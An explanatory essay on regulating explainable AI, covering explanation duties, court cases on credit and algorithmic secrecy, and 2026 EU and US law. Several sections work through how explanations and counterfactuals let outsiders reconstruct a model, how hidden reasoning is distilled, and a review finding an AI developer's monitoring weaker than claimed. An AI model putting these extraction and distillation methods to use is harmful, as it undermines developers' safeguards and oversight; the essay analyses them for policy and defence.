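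The paper's results are more favorable to regulation than its title suggests. In the 2022 version, requiring some level of explanation generally makes society better off, and the harm comes from requiring full explanations. Even without regulation, firms that use different methods and compete mainly on explanations choose to explain a share of 1 − 1/(36βt), which is 97 percent when βt is 1.

*Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, in the version *Marketing Science* published in 2025, finds that flexible rules are better for consumers than either full transparency or no regulation. In the Carnegie Mellon University article *Tepper School Study Finds Limited Explanations in AI Might Benefit Consumers*, Davis adds that firms that explain less may offer better products.

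The price war depends on the assumption that if both firms explain fully, every customer will find their explanations equally good. This seems unlikely. One bank's full explanation might be a clear letter and the other's a long table, and some customers would pay more for the letter. Borrowers also choose banks for reasons the model leaves out, such as a nearby branch. If any of these differences remained, the firms could still charge for them.

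The model also has no refused applicants, because every customer buys the product. It treats an explanation as an attractive feature of a loan, but the people who most need an explanation are those who were refused a loan. The firms in the model don't develop new methods, so it can't show whether a duty to explain would slow research.

### Whether developers would give up on methods

The claim that developers would abandon methods rests mostly on predictions. In ITIF's *Comments to the EU’s Article 29 Working Party* (2017), the Center for Data Innovation warned European privacy regulators that companies would limit how sophisticated their algorithms were if human reviewers had to consider all the available input and output data. Wallace and Castro predicted that the GDPR would leave Europe with "second-tier status" in AI.

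Even if European AI did fall behind after 2018, this wouldn't show that the duty to explain was the cause. Wallace and Castro themselves list nine features of the GDPR that affect AI, including limits on reusing data and people's right to have their data erased. Europe also differs from the United States in many other ways. None of the work described here separates the effect of a duty to explain from the effects of other rules, so it is still unclear how much the duty slows development.

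The history of American credit scoring is weak evidence against the prediction. Most of the largest banks were using scoring within a few years of the 1976 duty to give reasons, but they might have adopted it faster without the duty, and the reasons it required were brief and easy to give. Mohammadi and colleagues report that a similar American law on credit reports pushed the credit bureaus Experian and Equifax to work on AI models that produce better reasons. That law seems to have changed what the companies worked on without stopping them from using AI.

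The best-supported reply is that explanations can also help developers make progress by exposing faults. LIME revealed that a program was sorting posts about religion by irrelevant words, a readable model revealed the asthma pattern, and researchers used the sparse model's bracket-counting method to predict a mistake in ordinary models. But developers can examine their own models without a legal duty, and having to send applicants a few reasons might not make them do so.

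A readable model is also not always necessary to fix a fault. At a single cut-off, the readable model in the heart survey detected 75 percent of women's past heart attacks and 89 percent of men's. Bin Tareaf and colleagues reduced the average gap from 12.8 percentage points to 1 by editing the model. In an opaque model, using separate cut-offs for men and women reduced the gap to 1.1 points. The readable model was more useful for understanding the problem, however. Removing sex as an input still left a gap of about 4 points, and the model's curves showed how sex was connected with age, general health and smoking.

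Another reply is that the law could require explanations only for high-stakes decisions. This would reduce the number of explanations, but not by much for a mortgage lender, whose decisions are nearly all high-stakes. Wallace and Castro suggest also considering whether anyone can check the result. If a system says that a mole is cancerous, a doctor can check with a biopsy, however the system reached its conclusion. Nobody can check a refused loan in this way, so by their test, loan applicants have one of the stronger claims to an explanation.

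Supporters also hope that explanations will make people trust AI and adopt it sooner. Martens, Goethals and colleagues describe this as a potential benefit. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that 85 percent of businesses think transparency is critical to winning consumers' trust, but that figure doesn't measure how consumers behave. It also discusses Alex Chan's research on why people avoid explanations that are available to them. Even if explanations speed up adoption, they may not improve results, because people may also accept wrong advice more readily, as they did in Bansal and colleagues' experiments.

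## Whether explanations and disclosure expose proprietary methods

A company might refuse to explain its decisions, even if it could do so easily, because an explanation can reveal how its model works. A lender may have spent years building a scoring model, and a rival that copied it would save that effort. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues give two more reasons for secrecy in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018). People may game a model once they know how it works, and a model can leak sensitive information about the data it learned from.

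How much an explanation gives away depends mostly on the kind of model and on how many explanations one person can collect.

### How one explanation can reveal a whole formula

The refused loan applicant in the earlier example received three Shapley values: −8 for income, −6 for missed payments and −3 for debt. Each is a weight in the bank's formula multiplied by the applicant's distance from the average. Anyone who knows the averages can divide by that distance to get the weights back:

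- income: −8 ÷ (3 − 4) = 8
- missed payments: −6 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = −12
- debt: −3 ÷ (2 − 1) = −3

With these weights, the applicant's own figures add up to 24 − 12 − 6 = 6 points. The score was 26, so the constant must be 20, and the applicant has the bank's entire formula.

Keeping the averages secret doesn't help much, because two applicants can compare letters. Suppose a second applicant earns 20,000 euros, has missed no payments and owes 30,000 euros. This applicant's Shapley values are −16, 6 and −6. The two applicants' Shapley values for income differ by 8 points, and their incomes differ by 10,000 euros, which is one unit, so the weight on income is 8. The averages cancel out in the subtraction, and the same calculation gives the other two weights. With LIME, applicants wouldn't even need to compare letters, because its slopes for this formula are the weights.

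Counterfactuals can reveal just as much. In *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove that a single counterfactual can be enough to recover the whole decision rule of a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a cut-off. If the bank measures distance in a straight line, the nearest approved application lies directly across the boundary between refusal and approval, and the changes needed to reach it are proportional to the weights. For the refused applicant, those changes are about 5,200 euros more income, 0.77 fewer missed payments and 1,900 euros less debt. In the formula's units they are 0.52, −0.77 and −0.19, a ratio of 8 to −12 to −3. Someone who knows this ratio and one application that would only just pass can predict every decision the bank makes, though not the scores.

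No bank would tell an applicant to have missed 0.77 fewer payments, so this is close to a worst case. Some other ways of measuring distance, such as adding up the sizes of the changes, reveal less. Otto and colleagues show that a copier then needs one more counterfactual than the model has inputs, which would be four for this formula. The number of queries doubles if the bank gives only robust counterfactuals, meaning ones that would still work if the applicant's figures were slightly different. A bank can therefore partly protect its model by choosing which kind of counterfactual to give.

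These results also cover logistic regression, and Otto and colleagues point out that banks often face restrictions on using anything more complicated. But a formula this simple is hard to keep secret. It has four unknown numbers, so four applicants who know their scores and have sufficiently different files could work out the formula without any explanation. A notice that lists only "low income" and "missed payment" reveals far less than a score, because countless formulas could produce it.

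### Copying more complex models

More complex models take many more queries to copy. Milli and colleagues tested gradient explanations, which measure how fast the output changes with each input, much like LIME's slopes. They trained copies of several image models, first from the models' answers alone and then from both answers and gradients. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, describes a later experiment on a larger network, in which the copier had no images to start from. The table's last row comes from that experiment, and the other rows come from Milli and colleagues.

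| Model to copy | Queries without explanations | Queries with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer model for handwritten digits | 784 | 1 |
| Small network for handwritten digits, to 95% accuracy | 1,000 | 10 |
| The same kind of network for photographs | 10,000 | 100 |
| Larger network for photographs, to 81% accuracy | 20 million | 2.5 million |

Explanations saved the copier a smaller share of the work as the models became more complex. When Milli and colleagues tested two larger networks, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. A company could notice and block a customer who made 2.5 million queries, but it would be unlikely to notice one who made ten.

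Applicants are more likely to receive counterfactuals than gradients. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, used counterfactuals to copy small neural networks, including one that predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. Their copy agreed with the original about 92 percent of the time after 250 queries, each answered with one counterfactual, and 94 to 95 percent after 1,000. A copy made from 8,059 answers without counterfactuals agreed only 81 percent of the time. Counterfactuals make copying easier because each one supplies an example that gets the opposite decision.

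The copier in that experiment already had realistic records to send. A copier with no knowledge of the population used 1,000 queries to produce a copy that agreed with the original 84 to 86 percent of the time. Wachter and colleagues had recommended giving people several counterfactuals because it is more informative, but receiving several per query also made the copies more accurate.

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) presents a method that rebuilds decision trees and random forests so that the copy gives the same answer as the original for every possible input. The number of queries it needs grows more slowly than the size of the forest, probably because the trees in a large forest repeat one another. But the method needs the nearest possible counterfactual for every query, and the experiments on forests used only one dataset, with five features.

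Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe. In one of the studies they review, 100 queries with LIME or SHAP explanations were enough to closely copy a logistic regression model for breast cancer, but explanations of individual pixels didn't help to copy image models. They also find that a company can't fully protect itself by refusing to explain, because attackers can work out approximate explanations from a model's answers.

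A bank's model would be hard to copy from refusal letters, because each refused applicant gets one letter and 250 queries would mean 250 applications. Huang and Grote, and Freiesleben and colleagues, propose letting people test a limited number of changes to their own files, which would increase the risk. Aïvodji and colleagues warn that someone copying a model can spread queries over many accounts, but this is much harder to do with a bank that checks customers' identities than with an anonymous online service.

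Explanations can also expose the people they are about. Someone who knows the loan formula and the averages, and sees a Shapley value of −8 for income, can work out that the applicant earns 30,000 euros. Oksuz and colleagues describe a more general version of this attack, which researchers demonstrated on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. A bank should therefore protect an explanation as carefully as the applicant's file.

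One defence is to add random noise when generating counterfactuals. In an experiment that Oksuz and colleagues review, this removed much of the advantage that counterfactuals gave someone trying to copy the model. But applicants also receive the noisy counterfactuals, and may get worse advice from them.

### Why companies hide their models' reasoning

Companies that sell language models have more to lose, because a rival can train its own model directly on their models' written reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer give customers this reasoning as plain text. One reason is to prevent this kind of training, called distillation. Another is that the reasoning might reveal how a model's safety measures work, or contain harmful information that the model leaves out of its answer. It can also include users' data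 and other secrets from the conversation.

Hiding a model's reasoning makes its output harder to explain, because the final answer usually reveals even less than the chain of thought about what influenced the model. Hospital staff who see only the answer or a summary are less likely to notice that the model followed a colleague's note instead of the test results.

Hiding a model's full reasoning doesn't reliably prevent copying, either. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. The researchers expanded the models' visible summaries into longer reasoning and trained other models on it. The expanded reasoning didn't have to match the hidden reasoning, only to be about as useful for training. In a comparison with an open model, whose full reasoning was available, training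 on either the full or the expanded reasoning gave better results than no distillation.

A company could instead publish the reasoning in a form that is less useful to copiers. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) proposes altering the key steps, and finds that models trained on the altered text learn less from it. This may protect the company, but a user who took the altered text for an explanation would be misled, and an auditor monitoring the model might miss the step that mattered.

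### The dispute over distillation

In 2026 distillation became a dispute between governments. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the company redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic said it identified the companies from IP addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms.

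Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate method, which AI companies routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. It complains that these developers broke its terms of service and its ban on use in China, and quickly acquired abilities that had been expensive to develop. It also argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as those against helping to make biological weapons.

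The US government took up the complaint. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told federal agencies in April that actors based mostly in China were using proxy accounts to extract American models' capabilities. On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that the advisory named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, since at least late 2024.

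A Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson called the accusations groundless the next day, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. The ministry regards distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and had said in July that many US companies distilled Chinese models. It therefore accuses Washington of a double standard and of trying to suppress competition. Chen and Li add that the advisory contained no evidence.

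Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that some independent researchers also thought the US claims about that model lacked evidence, and that some pointed to its technical innovations. But Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026), which draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, finds that Chinese organisations use the output of leading American models in increasingly sophisticated ways. The article also notes that distillation is not illegal. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether distillation happens than about how much it has contributed to Chinese models and whether it is wrong.

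The dispute has only limited relevance to whether people should get explanations of decisions about them. Anthropic's figures work out at nearly 700 exchanges per account, whereas a refused applicant wants one short explanation of one decision. The copiers also wanted something different from what an applicant needs. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed and write it out step by step. That reasoning may well differ from how Claude actually reached the answer, but DeepSeek evidently thought it was worth collecting. Although the risk of distillation is a good reason for a company not to publish millions of chains of thought, it is a poor reason to refuse to tell a patient or borrower what decided their case.

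### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

Courts have had to decide what happens when a company says it can't explain a decision without revealing a trade secret. The leading European case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. A phone company refused a woman a mobile contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough.

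CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that it did not have to tell her more because of a trade secret, and lost in 2019. It had told CK that it calculated her score by giving equal weight to certain social and demographic data, but the court held that she could not understand from this how it had reached the score.

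The agency gave her no more information after that ruling, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had done enough. CK challenged this decision in the Vienna Administrative Court, which noticed that the information she had received, including a score, showed very good credit. Yet the assessment that led to the refusal had rated her unable to pay 10 euros a month. There were clear indications that the agency's explanation was false. CK could suspect this only because the explanation didn't fit the refusal, and she would have had no reason to doubt a false explanation with a low score.

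The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency should hand over. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people got the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, which would have let CK check whether the other information was true. Handing all this over would have exposed the formula and possibly other people's data. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of it European law required the agency to disclose.

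The court ruled in February 2025 that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful to what was done in her case, so a plausible account of how credit scores usually work would not be enough. If the agency had produced two different results for CK, it also had to explain the difference.

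But the explanation also has to be concise and intelligible. The court held that a company can't meet this requirement by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the process, and that a system's complexity doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual.

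Under this part of the ruling, the conflict with trade secrets is smaller than companies had feared, because the law doesn't require them to disclose the formula as the explanation. Some conflict remains, because a precise counterfactual can reveal a linear formula. The expert's list of scores was also meant to let CK check that the agency is telling the truth, and a counterfactual doesn't allow that.

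The court ruled separately that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see, and it may still side with the company. Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The court ruled that a country can't decide the outcome in advance like this, because each case needs its own assessment.

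### Who bears the cost of secrecy

American courts have reached different conclusions. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin reviewed a prison sentence imposed after a report gave the defendant's scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk that someone will reoffend. The defendant, Eric Loomis, argued that he couldn't challenge the scores because the developer kept secret how the program weighted its inputs. The court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers and public records used to produce the scores, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it required future reports to warn judges about the program's limits, including its secrecy, and ruled that a score must not be the deciding factor.

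By checking the inputs, Loomis could have corrected an error such as someone else's conviction being listed as his, but he could not have found out whether the program gave too much weight to his age. The judge learns from the warning that something may be wrong, but the warning gives no one the means to find the problem.

In 2017 a federal judge in Texas was less willing to accept this. The Houston school district rated its teachers with a secret program from the software company SAS, which estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test scores, and used the ratings to help decide whom to dismiss. The district didn't check the ratings itself. It conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores, and the teachers' expert had failed to do so even with much more access to the code than a teacher would get. The judge ruled that the teachers could go to trial on their claim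 that this denied them due process.

SAS could keep its secrets under this ruling. The judge reasoned that if an agency's use of a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to stop that use. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers couldn't verify.

The Houston approach seems the fairest of the three when the decision-maker can choose its supplier. In *Loomis*, the developer's secrecy disadvantaged the defendant, although he had no say in which program was used. In Houston, it disadvantaged the district, and a district that knows this will be more likely to ask, before signing a contract, for a system it can explain. The European approach is more useful to someone like CK, who wanted to know why she had been turned down. A ban on the agency's scores would not have told her. The American cases also depended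 on the constitutional duties of public bodies, which a private phone company doesn't have.

Disclosure to the public raises a harder problem, because a company can't limit who reads a published document. California requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state in December 2025, arguing that the law would destroy the value of its trade secrets and force it to speak against its will. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had described its supposed secrets too generally. The decision did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

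A summary of training data would be of little use to a refused loan applicant, but it could help an auditor, just as a description of what the health-costs algorithm predicted would have helped one. How much the summary would help a competitor depends on how detailed it is. A statement that a developer used public web pages and licensed books reveals almost nothing, while a list of every source and how the developer filtered it might save a competitor months of work.

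### Checking without publishing

A company can often let someone check its claims without making its methods public. Under the European directive on trade secrets, which the Court of Justice quotes, judges in trade secret cases can limit who sees documents and attends hearings, and can remove confidential passages from published judgments. At least one person from each side and that side's lawyers must still have access. European law also binds the staff of data protection authorities to professional secrecy, even after they leave.

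The procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet* may give the person less than that, because the authority or court can see material and then decide to withhold it from them. The person then has to rely on the authority or court to notice what is wrong. A judge may not be able to do this alone, as the Vienna court acknowledged when it appointed an expert.

Auditors can also work under a duty of confidentiality. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right as of July 2026, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It judged Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently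 ruling out misalignment.

METR saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of the report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public knows about this assessment only because METR was free to share it. Confidential review can correct a company's account of itself, although the public still has to trust the reviewer's summary of evidence it can't see.

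Outsiders can sometimes learn a good deal about a closed model without the company's cooperation. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to explain such a model from a collection of its past inputs and outputs, with no extra queries. SHAP and LIME test what happens when an input changes, which by default takes 500 extra queries per explanation for SHAP and 5,000 for LIME. Rule of Thumb instead learns how much knowing each feature helps to predict the system's output, and it trains on random subsets of the features so that it can make reasonable predictions from partial information.

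In one test, Rawal and colleagues measured how closely explanations of a model that predicts the outcomes of court appeals matched passages that people had marked as important. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, explanations from Rule of Thumb scored 0.77, those from SHAP 0.74 and those from LIME 0.62. An advocacy group could collect decisions from a few thousand loan applicants and analyse them in this way without the bank's permission.

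The group could not conclude that a feature caused a decision just because the feature helped to predict it. If people in one postcode tend to have low incomes, their postcode will help to predict refusals even if the bank's model never uses it. Agreement with people's markings is also weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, because the model may have relied on passages that no lawyer would consider important.

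None of these methods lets an applicant confirm that the bank used the model it says it used. Cryptography can do this. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll and colleagues proposed a procedure that would work for a bank roughly as follows:

1. Before it makes any decisions, the bank publishes a *commitment* to its model. This is a short code calculated from the model, and it works like a sealed envelope: nobody can read the model from it, and the bank can't later substitute a different model without being caught.
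2. When the bank scores an applicant, it also produces a *zero-knowledge proof*. This is a piece of data showing that the committed model gives this score for this applicant's file, without revealing anything else about the model.
3. The applicant, or someone acting for them, runs a program that checks the proof against the published commitment.
4. If there is a dispute, a court can order the bank to open the envelope and show it the model.

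This would have helped CK. If the agency had committed to a model, it could not have sent her and the phone company different scores and still proved that both came from the same model and data. The same method would also expose the swapped answers that Goyal and colleagues' simulated auditors couldn't detect from outputs alone.

The main obstacle has been the amount of computation. A proof for a short scoring formula is easy to produce, but a proof for a neural network has to cover every calculation the network makes. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) describes a system that can prove a single run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, producing a proof of less than 200 kilobytes. That delay is acceptable for a mortgage decision, but not for every reply from a chatbot.

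*ExpProof* (Yadav et al., 2025) extends the idea to explanations. It adapts LIME so that a company can prove it calculated an explanation correctly from its committed model. This would stop a bank from inventing reasons or quietly adjusting them, but it would not make LIME's approximation more accurate.

A proof that a bank applied the rule it committed to can't show that the rule is fair or that the applicant's file is accurate. A bank could commit to a rule that takes 10 points off everyone in a certain postcode, apply it consistently and pass every check. To rule this out, the bank would have to prove something about the rule itself, for example that its result doesn't depend on the postcode, and someone would first have to think to ask for that proof. A proof also doesn't stop an explanation from revealing the model. If the bank sends applicants exact Shapley values with a proof that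 they are correct, applicants can still recover a linear model's weights by dividing each value by the difference between their input and the average.

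## What the law requires in 2026

Whether a refused applicant gets an explanation depends mostly on the law. Some rules require an explanation to the person, some require a justification of the system, and others require disclosure to an authority or the public. The table sorts the main European and American rules by their primary requirement. The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and Regulation B implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

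| Main demand | Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation to the person | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | In force since 2018 |
| Explanation to the person | EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Applies from 20 November 2026 |
| Explanation to the person | AI Act, Article 86 | Applies from 2 August 2026, but possibly to no systems yet |
| Explanation to the person | Regulation B | In force |
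| Justification of the system | AI Act, requirements for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Justification of the system | Illinois SB 315, independent audits | Audits start in 2028 |
| Disclosure | AI Act, powers of the EU's AI Office | Apply from 2 August 2026 |
| Disclosure | California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| Disclosure | New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

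### Does the GDPR contain a right to explanation?

Article 22 of the GDPR covers fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. The person can usually contest the result, give their side and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) adds the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

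Neither article uses the word "explanation". It appears only in Recital 71, a part of the preamble that helps courts interpret the law but creates no rights. Goodman and Flaxman nevertheless argued in 2016 that the GDPR would create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist ...* (2017). They pointed out that legislators had kept the explanation of individual decisions out of the binding text, and that Article 15 repeats the wording of articles about what companies must tell people before any decision, when there is no decision to explain yet. On this reading, a bank could tell a refused applicant only that it considers income, debts and missed payments.

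Selbst and Powles argued in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if people can use it, for example to contest a decision. The Court of Justice later largely agreed, ruling in the Dun & Bradstreet case that people are entitled to an explanation of what was actually done with their data.

An earlier ruling, *SCHUFA* (2023), settled who has to explain a credit score used to refuse a loan. A bank had turned down an applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but would not say which factors it had used or how it weighted them. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would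 have to explain the score, because the agency could say it had made no decision and the bank could say it didn't know how the score was calculated.

After *SCHUFA*, a company can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests. But the ruling doesn't cover a recruiter who reads an AI system's ranking and then gives real weight to other evidence. Many systems only advise, so the GDPR leaves out many of the people they affect.

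### Credit, hiring and the AI Act

The Consumer Credit Directive closes part of this gap. A borrower can ask for an explanation whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person made the final decision. The explanation must be clear and comprehensible, and it must cover the logic and risks of the processing and how it affected the decision. The borrower can also ask the lender to review the assessment.

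The directive requires an explanation of a credit decision and also limits what can justify it. Górski quotes Article 18(3), which requires an assessment to rest on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. A bank that truthfully told an applicant it had refused them because of their postcode could satisfy the duty to explain and still break this rule. How well the directive works will depend on the national laws that put it into effect.

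Article 86 of the AI Act applies to more kinds of decision. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). They can claim this right from the *deployer*, the organisation using the system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only systems listed as high-risk in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* page includes sorting CVs, scoring exams and credit scoring among its examples of high-risk uses.

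Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions that people make based on a system's output. Suppose a recruiter interviews the ten applicants an AI system ranks highest. The applicant ranked fortieth could ask what part the ranking played. The employer would have to say that it determined who got an interview, but it is less clear whether "the main elements of the decision" include the reasons for the ranking. If they don't, the employer could comply without explaining anything about the model. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision, which would require the employer to say more.

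Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, so Górski thinks the credit directive displaces it for consumer loans. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, Article 86 is likely to have limited practical impact because it remains secondary to the GDPR. That is fair for fully automated decisions, but the GDPR right probably doesn't cover the recruiter's decision.

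### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

In June 2026 the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to approve changes to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament press release, *AI Act*, 2026). The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the AI Act was due to apply. It attributes the delay to technical standards that weren't ready and governments that had been slow to set up national authorities.

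The Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. Systems for the uses in Annex III now have until 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. These requirements are mostly about justifying the system. Developers must manage its risks, check its training data, document how it works and show that it is accurate enough. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real, because they delay the requirements without reducing demands that Raposo considers excessive.

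The Omnibus did not amend or expressly delay Article 86. Holistic AI's *Article 113* page, which reproduces the amended timetable, still gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. Article 86 has no date of its own, so the right is formally already in force.

People may not yet be able to use the right to an explanation in Article 86. One reason is that it covers only high-risk systems, and the section that classifies systems as high-risk has been postponed to December 2027. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, conclude that the practical reach of Article 86 follows the delayed timetable. One could object that Annex III lists the high-risk uses by name, so people can already tell which systems Article 86 covers.

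The other obstacle, which is harder to overcome, is the amended Article 111. Under it, the act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date only if the design later changes significantly. Deployers count as operators, and the exemption extends to further copies of the same model. If a company started selling a CV-sorting program in 2026 and never significantly changed its design, an employer could buy a copy in 2029 and apparently still owe rejected applicants no explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. The reach of the exemption will depend largely on whether courts treat retraining a system on new data as a significant change.

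The delay also applies to Article 13. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) says this article requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output. The paper proposes attaching a card to each explanation that states its meaning and limits. If Article 86 already applies, an employer could owe an applicant an explanation before the developer has any duty under the act to supply the information the employer needs.

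The Omnibus on AI did not change the GDPR. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that it was one part of a package the Commission published on 19 November 2025. A separate proposal in that package would loosen the GDPR's Article 22 by letting a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would make fully automated refusals easier to defend, though it would not by itself remove the right to information about their logic.

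The Omnibus postponed developers' duties but strengthened one regulator, the Commission's AI Office. The Office can order companies it supervises to give it access to their AI systems and explain them. It can also inspect premises, appoint outside auditors and impose fines. A company that refuses an inspection could have to pay up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The Office's authority mainly covers systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, such as a bank's own scoring model.

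### The fine against Uber

The largest GDPR penalty for automated decisions so far is the Dutch data protection authority's August 2026 fine against Uber. The European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* cites Articles 22 and 13 as the legal basis. Article 13 lists what companies must tell people when collecting their data, including how automated decisions work.

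The case began in 2020, when a French human rights association complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The French data protection authority, CNIL, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers for low customer ratings. No human took part in these decisions, and drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

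PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* dates the conduct to between 2018 and 2022 and puts the fine at about 1.85 percent of Uber's turnover, a little under half of the maximum. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports Uber's objection that 126 drivers had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That number leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber said it would appeal, so the fine may not stand.

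Even if it does, we can learn little from the case about how good an explanation has to be. The authority penalised Uber for leaving people out of the decisions and for telling drivers too little about them. It did not have to judge whether an explanation of a particular suspension was faithful. Uber could have avoided the complaint under Article 22 by having an employee properly review each case, even if the software remained just as opaque.

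### The United States, Britain and South Korea

American law gives no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but its rule on credit is older and more specific than Europe's. Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them that they can ask for those reasons. The lender cannot simply say that the applicant didn't reach the required score.

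The official commentary on Regulation B separates explanation from justification more clearly than most laws do. A lender must disclose the actual reason for refusing a loan, such as the age of the car it would pay for, even if the applicant can't see how that reason relates to repayment. The lender doesn't have to show that the reason is a good one. The 1976 requirement to justify any system that scores applicants by age still applies, and lenders must revalidate such systems periodically.

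The commentary also lets lenders choose the baseline, which can change which reason comes first. It suggests comparing the applicant either with everyone who applied or with those who scored at or just above the cut-off, and allows other methods that give similar results. In the earlier loan example, the first comparison puts low income first, while the second could put the missed payment first. The commentary accepts both methods, so a legal duty to give the "actual" reasons doesn't determine which reasons those are.

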